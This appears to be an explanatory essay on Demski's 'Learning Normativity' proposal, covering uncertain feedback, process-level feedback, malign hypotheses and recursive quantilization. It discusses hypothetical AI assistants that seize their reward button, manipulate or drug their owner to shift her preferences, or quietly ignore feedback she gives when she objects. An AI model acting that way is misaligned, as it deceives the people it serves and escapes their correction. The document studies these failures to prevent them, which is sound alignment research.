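| | Reinterpretable feedback | Form detailed hypotheses about what feedback means, and use them to spot corrupt feedback and interpret the rest |
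| Loss function | No perfect loss function | Manage without a function, at any level, that its designers would be happy to have it optimise |
| | Learning at all levels | Learn at every level instead of keeping some level fixed |
| | Between-level sharing | Apply what it learns at one level to the others |
| Process | Process-level feedback | Accept feedback on how it arrived at an answer |
| | Whole-process feedback | Accept such feedback about every part of itself that can adapt, including the part that handles feedback |
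| | Learned generalisation of process feedback | Work out from feedback which kinds of hypotheses are good or bad |

### Two ways to accept an uncertain label

Suppose a person labels a picture "cat". If a Bayesian learner treats the label as certain, its probability that the picture shows a cat becomes 1, and no later evidence can lower it. *Learning Normativity* considers two existing methods that avoid this by letting the person express doubt.

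The first is Jeffrey's rule, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The person says "cat, 90%", and the learner sets the probability of a cat to 0.9, whatever it was before. The learner then adjusts its other beliefs to fit. For any other hypothesis H:

new P(H) = 0.9 × P(H given cat) + 0.1 × P(H given no cat)

The second is virtual evidence, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The person gives only the strength of the evidence, for example that it favours a cat by 9 to 1. The learner multiplies its existing odds by 9. If its probability started at 0.5, its odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 0.9. If its probability started at 0.1, its odds go from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a probability of 0.5.

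| Probability of a cat before the label | After a Jeffrey update to 90% | After virtual evidence of 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the person thinks the picture probably shows a cat. A learner that is already 99% sure it does becomes less sure under Jeffrey's rule and more sure under virtual evidence. Jeffrey's rule makes sense here if she has already taken into account everything the learner knows. If she has only glanced at the picture, her opinion should count as a little more evidence for a cat, as it does under virtual evidence.

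*The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) gives an example in which the choice makes a large difference. One person in 100 has a certain disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. A positive result therefore means about a 15% chance of disease, and a negative result about 0.1%. Now suppose someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive.

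- Under Jeffrey's rule, the chance of disease is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%.
- Under Pearl's method, the glimpse counts as evidence of 4 to 1 for a positive result. But only about 6% of tests come out positive, so even after the glimpse the probability of a positive result is only about 20%. The chance of disease is then about 3%.

Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule for corrections, where a surprising new state of affairs replaces what the learner expected, and Pearl's method for improvements, where new evidence adds to what the learner knows. He admits that this guidance is vague. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) finds that most earlier researchers who compared the two methods avoided saying when each is more appropriate.

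The order of feedback also matters under Jeffrey's rule. If one person says "cat, 90%" and another then says "cat, 30%", the learner ends at 0.3, but it ends at 0.9 if they speak in the opposite order. With virtual evidence of 9 to 1 for a cat and 7 to 3 against, a learner that starts at even odds ends at 27 to 7, or about 0.79, in either order.

Demski prefers virtual evidence to Jeffrey's rule, which requires someone to be confident that 90% is the correct final probability. He expects that to be a big problem in practice. Virtual evidence requires the person to judge only the direction and strength of the evidence. He mentions a related machine learning technique, soft labels, which spread a label over several classes. A picture labeled "60% cat, 40% dog" carries information about both animals, so a system can learn more classes than it has examples.

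### Why doubt is not reinterpretation

Under either method, later evidence about the picture can outweigh the label. If a learner has odds of 9:1 for a cat and then hears the animal bark, which favours a dog by 81 to 1, its odds become 9:81 and the probability of a cat falls to 0.1. But neither method lets the learner revise how strongly the label counts as evidence.

If it later discovers that this person labels pictures at random just before lunch, it should disregard this label and all her others from that time of day. But Jeffrey's rule has already turned the label into a probability of 0.9, and virtual evidence has turned it into a factor of 9. Both methods represent how likely the animal is to be a cat, but neither represents how reliable the person is.

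A learner that can reinterpret feedback needs hypotheses about the person as well as about the picture. Suppose it thinks her labels before lunch are equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and that the picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. If the picture shows a cat, the chance that she writes "cat" is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. If it shows a dog, the chance is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3. So when she writes "cat", the probability of a cat rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the learner then finds out from other pictures that her labels before lunch are random, the probability falls back to 0.5, and if it finds out that they are right 90% of the time, the probability rises to 0.9. It can make the same correction to every label she gave before lunch.

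Demski wants a system that considers a range of possible meanings for each piece of feedback. People often use "weird" to mean "unusual", but sometimes they mean "bad", and when they say they don't understand something, they often mean that they don't endorse it.

Feedback should also remain useful when the system changes the concepts it uses to describe the world. If people have sorted thousands of foods into fruit and vegetables, the system should keep whatever it learned from those labels even if it decides the distinction is no use to botanists or cooks. It should also keep what it learned from lessons in formal grammar, even if it concludes that nouns and verbs are less tidy categories than its teachers believed.

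In the lunch example, somebody still had to supply the two hypotheses about the person and the rule that links her labels to the pictures. If these are wrong, the system will misinterpret her feedback. One reader proposed starting from a model of the person as someone trying to communicate, but Demski worried that the system could never get beyond a model that its designers had built in. A system that learns what feedback means seems to have no fixed loss function, because the loss depends on that meaning.

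### Learning at every level

In 2018 Demski had accepted that each step up leaves a new problem. In 2020 he gave two reasons for wanting to learn at every level anyway, instead of keeping one fixed. People can write a roughly correct loss function for each level, though not a perfect one, and they can give useful feedback at each level.

The letter-writing assistant shows why feedback at a higher level can be valuable. Suppose its owner presses the button for every short letter and no long ones. As before, she may like short letters and press for "good", or like long letters and press for "bad". If these two possibilities were equally likely initially, they are still equally likely after a thousand presses, so the assistant has learned nothing about which letters she likes. If she now tells it that she presses the button for letters she likes, it can use that one remark to interpret all thousand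 presses. The remark could itself be a joke or a mistake. If the assistant treats the remark as 9-to-1 evidence for its literal meaning, it concludes with 90% probability that she likes short letters. To do better, it would have to learn how far to trust remarks of this kind, which is a question for the next level up.

There are infinitely many of these levels, and people can give explicit feedback at only a few. If the assistant had to learn about each level separately, it would remain very uncertain about the higher ones, and that uncertainty would make it almost impossible to learn at the lower ones. Demski therefore wants to "collapse all the levels into one learner" that applies the same lessons at every level. For example, if the owner judges letters badly when she is tired, she probably also explains her judgements badly then.

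Demski suggests Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as a good starting rule for every level above the lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this preference alone cannot separate values from biases, so the system would also need other information. Demski compares his approach with recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. That method also breaks the problem of specifying a loss function into smaller ones, but it does not aim for a single learner that can take in information at all levels.

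### Feedback on how the system thinks

Sometimes a person can see that a method is wrong even though she finds nothing wrong with the answer. Suppose the assistant writes an excellent letter, and its owner discovers that it chose the wording by predicting what would make her press the button. She has good reason to object to how the assistant wrote the letter.

Demski argues that feedback on answers alone cannot eliminate wireheading or manipulation. When a reader asked for a source, he said he had not found one and gave his reasoning instead. The problem is the same as with the labels for bridge-building. A model in which reward comes from the button predicts reward at least as well as a model in which reward comes from what the owner values, and it predicts better if she sometimes presses the button by mistake. More data would therefore not help.

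Manipulation arises in a similar way. The most accurate model may be one in which a person's values are whatever her feedback indicates. Under that model, nothing the system does to her can corrupt her feedback, so manipulation only reveals what she really wants. With process-level feedback, people could mark these models down directly, despite their accuracy.

This kind of feedback also blurs the line between outer and inner alignment. The inner problem exists because training scores a system's outputs but not its internal workings. Demski argues that if people could give feedback on all of those workings, there would be no separate inner problem. He admits that the right feedback would be hard to give, since people cannot expect to understand every model they would have to judge.

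The feedback would also have to apply to the whole system. Suppose level 1 writes the letters, and level 2 adjusts level 1 in response to comments on how level 1 works. If nobody can comment on level 2, it has an inner alignment problem of its own, and adding a level 3 to supervise it would only move the problem to level 3. Demski wants a single level that can accept feedback about itself.

### When deleting a bad program helps its neighbour

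For a Bayesian learner, process-level feedback is feedback about hypotheses. Some hypotheses may be malign, meaning they predict well but pursue aims of their own. A person can in principle remove a malign hypothesis by setting its probability to zero, but she has to find every one herself, because the learner doesn't generalise from those she has removed.

Demski illustrates this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs and shorter programs start with higher probability. Programs that begin with the same code, or prefix, form a branch. They can have a lot in common, because a prefix can define a new programming language for the rest of the program. If one program in a branch turns out to be malign, that is a reason to suspect the others.

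Suppose there are only three programs. A1 and A2 share a prefix and have a probability of 0.3 each, and B has 0.4. A person discovers that A1 is malign and deletes it. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.7, so the learner divides each by 0.7 to make them add up to 1 again:

| Program | Before | After deleting A1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 |

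The branch as a whole falls from 0.6 to 0.43. But A2, which the discovery should have made more suspect, has become more probable.

An obvious remedy is to add a judge that learns from the person's verdicts to estimate how likely each program is to be malign. After the verdict on A1, the judge might give A2 a 90% chance of being malign, because it shares a prefix with A1, and B a 10% chance. The learner multiplies each program's probability by its chance of being benign, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for A2 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B. After rescaling, A2 has about 0.08 and B has about 0.92, so the feedback has now generalised as the person wanted.

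But the system also learned the judge, so the judge could be malign too. Another possible judge fits the person's single verdict, that A1 is malign, just as well, but gives A2 a 10% chance of being malign and B a 90% chance. With this judge, A2 gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and B gets 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so A2 rises to about 0.87. The person can comment only on programs, so she cannot tell the system that this judge reasons badly. If the designers add a judge of judges, nobody can comment on that one.

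Demski saw no easy way to model such judgements without creating a top level that is closed to feedback. He wanted the system to judge itself, although he recognised that it might then reinterpret people's feedback in malign ways. He also allowed that Bayesian learning might be the wrong framework for this problem.

### What would still be missing

*Learning Normativity* presents all this as a first step towards one possible approach to inner alignment. The approach is for people who want a system to learn how to avoid malign hypotheses, instead of solving that problem in advance, and who don't think any part of the system can safely be exempt from feedback. Demski argues that they first need to say what learning means in such a setting. He makes the same point to Armstrong, who had often argued that Bayesian learners can avoid many safety problems if they have the right prior information.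 Some of that information would have to be about which ways of thinking are acceptable, and there was no known way to give it to a Bayesian learner.

Even with such a mechanism, Demski expected at least three further obstacles:

- Transparency: people would still need the much better tools for seeing inside AI systems that Demski had thought necessary in 2018. The system would also have to generalise from simple cases that people can judge to difficult ones that they cannot. This will be hard if they can judge only very simple cases.
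- A benign starting point: a system that interprets feedback in a malign way can turn every correction to its own purposes. It therefore has to start out benign, with interpretations that people can trust even if they are simplistic. Demski hoped that there would be a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which feedback leads the system towards better interpretations.
- Running untrusted code: a straightforward version of the system has to run its hypotheses to find out what they predict. If it runs a program that has a probability of one in a billion, and the program exploits a flaw in the computer, the low probability offers no protection.

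The second obstacle limits what the criteria could achieve even if a system met all nine. Every part of the system would be open to correction, but its designers would still have to trust its initial state enough for correction to work.

One reader suggested a more practical way to give process-level feedback, in which a person supervises a model with help from an earlier version of it. The developers would train the new model on this supervisor's feedback and also to match the supervisor's judgements. Demski accepted that this could work in some form, but wanted a general theory of how a system generalises from such feedback. He thought each of his criteria was probably achievable on its own, and was mainly interested in what would happen when a system had to meet several at once.

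### Four motivations

By March 2021 Demski was still satisfied with the criteria but not with his explanation of why they mattered. He set out four arguments for them, each starting from a different criterion or goal.

The first argument starts from outer alignment, where value learning replaces one imperfect loss function with another. Learning at all levels addresses this problem directly, because the system treats its loss function at every level as uncertain and keeps improving it. The other criteria follow from what such a system would need. For example, people have systematic biases, so the system must be able to reinterpret their feedback.

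The second argument is that a system should be able to recover from its designers' mistakes. When people write a loss function, they mean something like "good things are roughly in this direction", but the system treats it as "good things are precisely this". Designers can also make mistakes in how they build the system, and whole-process feedback would let people teach it a completely new way of doing things. If it also generalised from their corrections, it could avoid similar mistakes before anyone pointed them out.

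The third argument starts from process-level feedback. Developers can already penalise a neural network for features of its internal workings, but Demski knew of no theory of this as rigorous as the theories of other kinds of learning. He thought such a theory would have to explain how feedback generalises, and the example of the judge shows why it would also have to cover the whole process. If feedback about one level serves as data for the next, the system can generalise at every level. The criteria about imperfect feedback and imperfect loss functions matter less in this argument.

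The fourth argument comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of what learning systems can guarantee. A common kind of guarantee is a regret bound, which limits how much worse a learner can do than the best of its hypotheses. For Bayesian prediction, the bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let w be the prior probability of some hypothesis h. The learner's prediction is an average over all its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, so the probability it gives to any sequence of data is at least h's share of that average:

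P(data) ≥ w × P(data given h)

Now measure the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened, so that confident mistakes cost the most. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives:

learner's loss ≤ h's loss + log(1/w)

If h starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the extra loss is at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is. The same argument works for every hypothesis the learner considers.

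The bound covers predictions about data, but Demski pointed out that Bayesian methods such as Solomonoff induction have no regret bound for updates about hypotheses. A person can tell the learner that A1 is malign, and it will accept this, but she may then have to report every similar program as well, even if there are a million. Demski called this "a pretty big hole in Bayesian learning theory" and wanted loss bounds for as many kinds of feedback as possible.

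Demski had some reason to think that learning theory could be extended this way. Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computing power and guarantees good predictions only if the truth is among its hypotheses. MIRI researchers had already gone beyond both restrictions with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It satisfies a very broad regret bound, from which many other desirable properties follow. Uncertain feedback would be one more kind for such a theory to cover. Reinterpretable feedback would be a more radical addition, since it would need a theory of how a system learns to learn.

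### How hard is whole-process feedback?

The March 2021 arguments led to a discussion of how difficult whole-process feedback would be. One reader had expected Demski to say that the difficulty was transparency, because people's thoughts about the world, thoughts about those thoughts and so on seem to mix freely, and in a learned system they would be hidden in the same black box. Demski agreed that transparency was a challenge, but said the problem would remain even with magical tools for seeing inside the system. He was trying to design the system that people would want to use with those tools. It wouldn't need to sort its thoughts into levels, as long as it could accept feedback on any of them.

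Another reader thought that a couple of people working part-time could probably solve the problem in a few years. He imagined a system that logs its thoughts, with a component that judges the log and modifies the system, and sometimes itself, based on its judgments. He thought the system might need too much computing power or might accidentally remove its own ability to improve further, but neither problem seemed insurmountable to him.

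Demski agreed about the timescale and said he was not claiming that the problem was even a multi-year obstacle. He had stressed the difficulty mainly because he expected readers to suggest adding another level, which doesn't solve the problem. But he also explained why he did not yet know how such a system should update its beliefs.

Each hypothesis would make claims about the world and about how to evaluate hypotheses, including itself. How much the system trusts a hypothesis could then depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. For example, suppose that H implies that programs like K are unreliable, and that H and K predict an observation equally well. Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. But if H becomes more probable because other hypotheses predicted the observation badly, then H's low rating of K should get more weight, and K's probability should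 fall relative to H's. If K rates H highly, that fall removes some of the support for H, which gives H's rating of K less weight. Demski said that this seems to violate Bayes' rule, and that it was quite unclear how all of it should work.

He also pointed out that the system would have to meet the other criteria at the same time. Each criterion might have an easy solution by itself, but it might not be possible to combine those solutions.

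## November 2020: how the proposal changes the delegation problem

*Learning Normativity* describes how a system should be able to learn from people. On 18 November Demski published a more philosophical companion, *Normativity* (2020), about what the system would be learning. Its account of human values affects what a principal can hand over to a successor and what she has to trust in doing so, though Demski does not discuss robust delegation there.

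### What "should" depends on

What the letter-writing assistant should write depends on its owner's goals and on the facts, or at least on what the assistant believes the facts are. The assistant is unsure of her goals, so it needs beliefs about those too. It then has to choose what to write despite this uncertainty, and people disagree about the right way to do that. Demski calls these inputs "givens".

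He argues that whenever someone claims to have a complete set of givens, there can be reasonable doubt about how to use them. Suppose the owner is writing to a friend whose business has failed, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would put kindness before honesty. It could write the kindest possible letter, or one that is fairly kind and fairly honest. A rule for choosing between these would be another given, and someone could reasonably doubt how to apply it too.

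Demski uses "normativity" to mean the information at all these levels, which someone would get by unpacking the word "should" forever. He guesses that human values are this kind of information. If he is right, a system that learns only a person's utility function misses part of her values.

Demski's main reason for pursuing the idea is practical. It was the first approach that gave him some way to address wireheading, manipulation and Goodhart's law and that he didn't feel would obviously go badly wrong in some other way. He doesn't expect an AI system's choice of decision theory to be an especially large danger.

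### Descriptive and normative accounts of values

A descriptive account of someone's values consists of facts about her, such as what she would do in each situation, how her brain's reward systems work and which arguments she would accept. Demski thinks a normative account has no such ground truth. She has a process for changing her mind, which can revise any particular value. The process includes beliefs about what makes a change of mind legitimate, and she can revise those too.

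Suppose the owner agrees to almost anything that someone proposes confidently late at night. A descriptive account would include this among the facts about which arguments persuade her. On a normative account, she can regard it as a flaw and discount what she agreed to. A successor that knew only the descriptive facts could get her approval for nearly any plan by proposing it that way.

Demski worries that many approaches to value learning aim at the descriptive account, because they settle on one proxy, such as what people say they value or what their choices reveal. More careful definitions can also fail. For example, a person's values could be defined as what she would conclude after thinking for a very long time, but that much thinking might drive her mad or cause her values to drift. Demski would give the system several such proxies, point out their flaws, and comment on how it reasons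 about the flaws. The system would then try to work out what all the proxies were meant to approximate.

Demski answers the possible objection that this never arrives at an explanation with a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. An explanation of how something works has to end somewhere, but a person can go on questioning her reasons indefinitely. She has to question them with her current intelligence, even though it partly depends on the assumptions she is questioning. In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky traces his view to the problem of building an AI that applies its principles of reasoning to itself while rewriting its own code. He adds that Chris Hibbert had compared his view to the philosopher William Bartley's pan-critical rationalism, in which every position is open to criticism, including pan-critical rationalism itself.

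### Neither foundationalist nor anti-foundationalist

Foundationalism is the view that reasoning should start from fixed basic assumptions. For reasoning under uncertainty, these might be the axioms of probability, a prior that favours short programs, and Bayes' rule. Demski thinks all three are inadequate foundations because the axioms don't tell a reasoner with limited time what to do, a prior based only on length favours some malign hypotheses, and highly capable systems cannot keep strictly to Bayes' rule. Logical induction makes progress on all three problems, so it or some later theory could become the new foundation. Demski asks whether anyone needs to find a final foundation.

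Demski calls his position "afoundationalist". He wants a formal theory that makes weaker assumptions than usual and would "get out of the way" if someone found a real foundation. He doesn't reject foundations, and he complains that anti-foundationalist positions tend to give up without answering questions, though he allows that he may not understand them.

The commenter romeostevensit preferred circular justification to an infinite series, because human brains are finite. On this view, people are like sailors repairing a ship at sea, who stand on some planks while they replace others. Demski did not object to circular arguments, but he thought theories built on them usually rely on a fixed definition of coherence, which a strong optimiser could exploit like any other proxy. His own claim was also more about uncertainty than justification. He held that people are unsure at every level and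 have to manage that somehow.

Demski's reason for describing the ship as a series of levels is directly relevant to delegation. People may want a successor that thinks better than they do. The simplest way to get one is to run the same process faster, but the ship could get worse as it changes. If the system can also represent how the process should change, it can try to distinguish good ways of speeding it up from bad ones.

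### Infinite ordinals and infinite cardinals

Putting a supervisor above all the finite levels seems only to create another level that nobody supervises. Demski uses an analogy from the mathematics of infinity to explain how he hopes to avoid this.

Ordinals describe positions in an order. If a queue has a person at each of the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, someone who joins behind all of them takes a new position, which mathematicians call ω. The next person takes position ω + 1, and another can always join behind. A supervisor at level ω would therefore need another at level ω + 1.

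Cardinals describe how many things there are. If the newcomer goes to the front and everyone else moves back one place, the queue occupies the same positions as before, so it has as many people as it had without the newcomer. Mathematicians call this number ℵ₀, and ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀. Demski wants a level that is like ℵ₀ in this respect, so that adding another level on top gives nothing new. Such a level would have to oversee itself as well as everything below it.

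The analogy describes the property he wants but gives no way to build it. There are also cardinals larger than ℵ₀, although nobody can reach them by adding one. Jérémy accepted that a level which takes feedback about itself would stop the regress, but said the result would depend heavily on its initial prior, so two such systems might reach different conclusions about what feedback means. He added that merging all the levels works only if they contain a finite amount of useful information, so that higher levels don't keep becoming more important.

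### Trusting a way of changing one's mind

Demski's idea of a legitimate process comes from Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism, a version of which Demski had defended earlier in 2020. Jeffrey rejected the view that a rational person changes her beliefs only by applying Bayes' rule to something she has observed. People also change their minds by thinking. For example, a mathematician may become 95% confident that a number is prime after applying a rule of thumb, without observing anything new about the world.

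A standard argument for Bayes' rule is that a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from anyone who updates differently. Demski points out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows in advance how the person will update. If the person doesn't know this, it is no surprise that a bookmaker who does can beat them. Radical probabilism therefore allows almost any single change of belief, except from a probability of zero to a positive one.

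A series of changes in belief is much more constrained than a single change. Suppose the owner's confidence that her assistant is reliable never stops falling below 40% and rising back above 60%. When her confidence is low, a bookmaker can pay her $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if the assistant is reliable, then sell it back to her for $0.60 when her confidence is high. He makes $0.20 each time, so a rational person's beliefs have to settle eventually.

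Her present beliefs also have to match what she expects to believe later. Suppose she is 60% confident today, but expects to be 40% confident on average after thinking about it overnight. The bookmaker sells her the $1 ticket for $0.60. He also pays her $0.40 for a promise to give him, tomorrow, a sum in dollars equal to her confidence at that time. If her confidence tomorrow is p, he collects p dollars on the promise and spends them on buying back the ticket. He keeps $0.20 whatever p turns out to be. She can avoid this only if:

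P_today(X) = the average value she now expects for P_tomorrow(X)

This follows from a stronger condition, which Demski calls strong self-trust:

P_today(X, given that P_tomorrow(X) = y) = y

Under this condition, if she learned today what she would believe tomorrow, she would believe it today. Demski says the condition is slightly too strong in certain cases, and that logical induction uses a weaker one.

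Even so, she should not trust whatever she believes tomorrow. If she learned that a pill would make her 90% confident, that would be no reason to be 90% confident now. Her trust applies to beliefs she reaches through a process she considers legitimate, and the pill interrupts that process. Demski takes a similar view of values. He ties them to a person's trust in the reasoning that refines and extends them, rather than to a fixed utility function.

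She can trust someone else's beliefs in the same way. If Q is the probability that her assistant gives, she trusts it about X when:

P(X, given that Q(X) = y) = y

But the theory doesn't require her to. Demski notes that two people can both be perfectly rational by its standards and never trust each other, however long they think. They will eventually agree where good feedback is available, as it often is for predictions. Agreement is harder to reach on what a letter ought to say, because there may be no later observation that settles it. So the owner cannot rely on a successor just because it reasons coherently.

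One reader asked whether a radical probabilist could have such a loose idea of legitimacy that she trusted anything she came to believe. Another pointed out that the argument about expected beliefs assumes she can model her own future beliefs and won't manipulate them to win the bet. Demski admitted that people cannot say exactly what counts as a legitimate continuation of their own thinking. He thought this had implications for AI alignment but did not spell them out.

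### What the principal hands over

Demski and Garrabrant had described a successor that must serve the principal's goal even though the principal cannot write it down. Value learning keeps this aim and gives the successor a rule for finding the goal. *The Pointers Problem* describes the result as having aligned goals without having the same goals. The successor aims to cooperate with "human goals" before it has a full description of them, so its own value function can be much simpler than a human one. But such a compact pointer to human goals seems to invite wireheading and manipulation.

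If Demski is right about values, the principal needs to hand over a process of correction that can revise any of its own standards, instead of values. He does not put it this way, but it follows from combining his account with the delegation problem.

| What the owner hands over | In the letter-writing case | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Write short, polite letters | The goal |
| A rule for finding the goal | Write what she likes, where a press means that she likes it | The meaning of a press |
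| A process of correction | Work out what she would endorse, including what her presses mean and how to judge that | The underlying learning system |

This changes what counts as a failure. A successor that was given a goal fails the owner if it later pursues a different one. But if she hands over a process, the successor may adopt standards she has never held, as long as it reaches them in a way she would accept. It might fail her by keeping all her present standards, because those would include the ones she was about to correct.

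People already treat their later selves like this. Someone who starts a degree in philosophy expects it to change her opinions and does not regard that as a betrayal. She would think differently about a course that used hypnosis, even if it left her with the same opinions as the degree would have.

### If it can revise anything, what constrains it?

Bunthut, another commenter on *Normativity*, saw a tension in the proposal. Demski wants a strong formal theory, and a formal theory has assumptions. If the system must keep those assumptions, it can't revise everything. If it can revise them too, no principle of rationality constrains it, only physical limits.

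Demski replied by comparing a programmable computer with an arbitrary blob of matter. The computer has a rigid structure that its programs cannot change, but it imposes very few assumptions on what they do. Programming languages designed to let programs rewrite themselves usually still leave the hardware fixed. Solomonoff induction also makes few assumptions, because it can learn a wide variety of programs, but it cannot learn to stop using Bayes' rule to choose between them. Demski was aiming for something in between, which could have a fixed underlying learning system but still be able to learn any particular way of selecting hypotheses.

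So the proposal does keep something fixed. Bunthut found this close to the original point, which was that a person's neurons keep learning roughly as they always have, whether or not she thinks that method is valid. But Bunthut also wanted an AI system that could consider running on other hardware, since an embedded agent cannot fully trust the hardware it has.

The computer comparison shows that a system can be very flexible without being formless, but it does not show that the system's revisions will be good, because the same computer will run a helpful program or a harmful one. The conditions from radical probabilism rule out some bad patterns of revision, such as changing one's mind forever, but they do not separate good values from bad ones. Lyle Zynda (2006), in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, defends Jeffrey against the related charge that it is inconsistent to call probabilities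 subjective and also call some judgements better than others. Even if he is right, the owner still needs a reason to think that her successor's judgements will be among the better ones, and most of that reason has to come from the system's starting point and the feedback it gets.

Bunthut also asked how confused beliefs could mean anything in such a system. For example, many young children think the words of their own language are the real names of things. Demski suggested that the meaning of such a belief lies mostly in how the child uses it. The child thinks each thing has one correct name, that parents can say what it is, and that other names are mistakes. Bunthut replied that confused beliefs often have no coherent use. Someone can adjust her view of a situation in steps that each seem right to her, and arrive back at the original situation with a different view of it.

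This is a practical problem if people's feedback is confused in the same way. The owner might tell her assistant to be "completely honest and never hurtful", and then give different verdicts on the same letter depending on which letters she had just read. A fixed rule for interpreting her would give the assistant a definite reading, though possibly a wrong one. Without one, the assistant has to work out what she means while also working out how to use what she says.

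### Embedded reflective consistency

In March 2021 a reader of Demski's four arguments for the criteria proposed another constraint, "embedded reflective consistency". Under this constraint, a theory that guides an agent has to cover the agent itself, including what will happen if that agent follows the theory. The theory is consistent in this sense if it scores well by its own objective. For example, an agent that believes something, and also believes that this belief probably came from deception, has to change one of the two beliefs.

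The idea explains why several of Demski's criteria belong together. A process that makes a theory consistent has to judge how the agent thinks, including how it makes these judgments. As Demski and Garrabrant had stressed, an embedded agent also has to treat its own parts as possibly broken, so it must be able to revise any of them.

The reader also hoped that the process would tolerate small mistakes. Designers would put in a theory that might be inconsistent and get out a consistent one. There are probably far fewer consistent theories, and probably no gradual path from one to another. So if the process is continuous, a small mistake in the starting theory would not change the result.

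However, continuity everywhere would be too strict a requirement. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes the starting theory, and the process ends in one of two consistent theories, one benign and one malign. If a small change to the number never affects the result, every starting point leads to the same theory. If both results are possible, there is a boundary between the starting points that lead to each, and a tiny mistake near it can change the outcome. The designers would have to start well inside the benign region, which is the basin of attraction that Demski had hoped for. They could not find that region by checking for consistency, since a malign theory can also rate itself well by its own objective.

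### The reward button again

If the assistant has a fixed rule that every press of its owner's button means a good letter, it has a reason to take control of the button once it is capable enough. The observation-utility agents of *Stable Pointers to Value II* have no such reason, but they may still gain by manipulating their owner. Under Demski's proposal, the owner can tell the assistant that a press counts for less if the assistant caused it, and that a change in what she wants doesn't count if she would reject the way it happened.

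Letting the agent be uncertain about which changes of preference are legitimate does not by itself help with the drug example. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, a 1% chance that a person's drugged preferences were her true ones was enough to make the agent drug her, because the reward would be so large. If the agent instead assigns a 1% chance that a drugged change of mind is legitimate, the calculation comes out the same.

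Feedback on the calculation itself would help. The owner could object that nobody should risk her mind on a 1% chance, however large the prize. Demski treats such judgements about how to use uncertain beliefs as part of what the system has to learn. An agent with a fixed rule of maximising expected value could not accept the objection in that form, but an agent that can revise its rules could, provided it had learned enough to interpret the objection correctly before the drug became an option.

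That condition makes the starting point important. An assistant that began by assuming every press shows what its owner wants could interpret her objection as one more preference to change with the drug. She no longer has to trust one permanent interpretation of her presses, but she has to trust the initial interpretations to last until she has corrected them. She also has to trust the underlying learning system, which her feedback may never affect.

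She still can't follow all of the successor's reasoning either. Suppose the assistant begins to ignore the presses she makes in the evening. It may have learned, correctly, that she is too tired by then to judge a letter, or it may have found that the evening is when she objects to its plans. At first, its behavior would look the same to her in either case. She could ask it to explain, but checking every revision this way would defeat the purpose of delegating.

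Demski had written that at some point such a system would reason enough like people that the remaining differences wouldn't matter. Adam Shimi asked when people could stop teaching it. Demski answered that they would stop after a certain amount of learning, rather than at a certain level. By then the system could produce new reasoning at higher levels, similar to the feedback people would have given, and its uncertainty about what they value would be close enough to their own. But he admitted that what counts as "close enough" depends on what it means for people to have particular philosophical standards, which nobody can define.

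## November 2020: the first formal model

*Learning Normativity* ends with a mathematical model of the recursive quantilization that Demski had sketched in 2018. In the sketch, quantilizers selected the safe distributions that other quantilizers drew from. In the model, they also select the value function that ranks the options and the fraction q of top-ranked options to pick from. The quantilizers that make these selections use inputs that further quantilizers select, and so on.

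### One kind of unit for every level

If one quantilizer picked letters, another picked value functions and another picked safe distributions, a lesson about one kind of object would not carry over to the others. Demski therefore has every quantilizer pick the same kind of object, which he calls a "unified type for all arguments", or UTAA. Each of these units supplies four things:

- an output o, such as a letter
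- a value function V, which scores units
- a safe distribution S over units
- an optimisation parameter q, which is the fraction to pick from

No computer could store V as a table with a score for every possible unit. A unit is therefore a compact program or neural network that can produce the four things when the system needs them. This should also help the system generalise, and it lets people and other units inspect a unit's code.

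Each quantilization takes three units, a, b and c, and returns a new one:

Q(a, b, c) = a unit picked at random from the best fraction q of S, where V comes from a, S from b and q from c

Suppose b's safe distribution gives equal weight to 100 units and c's fraction is 0.05. The quantilizer ranks the 100 units by a's value function and picks one of the top five at random. In the last round, the owner of the letter-writing assistant receives the letter in the chosen unit. In earlier rounds, the chosen unit supplies a value function, a safe distribution or a fraction for the next round.

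The value functions therefore have to score whole units, not just letters. A unit might contain an excellent letter but also a value function that scores flattery highly, and that function would do harm if the system used the unit to judge others.

A suitable value of q follows from the chance of a catastrophe under the safe distribution and the chance that the designers will accept.

### A tree of quantilizers

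The last round uses three units. If each came from its own quantilization, the round before used nine. A tree with n rounds needs 3ⁿ starting units, which is 59,049 for ten rounds.

The last round picks the letter. The round before it picks, among other things, the value function that ranks the candidates in the last round. The round before that picks the value function that ranks the candidate value functions. Each extra round therefore adds a level of learning. Demski wants a tree so large that another round would make no difference.

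He expresses this as a condition on a distribution D over units. D is a stationary distribution if Q(a, b, c) has the distribution D when a, b and c are independent draws from D. The system can draw a unit from D and give the user that unit's output.

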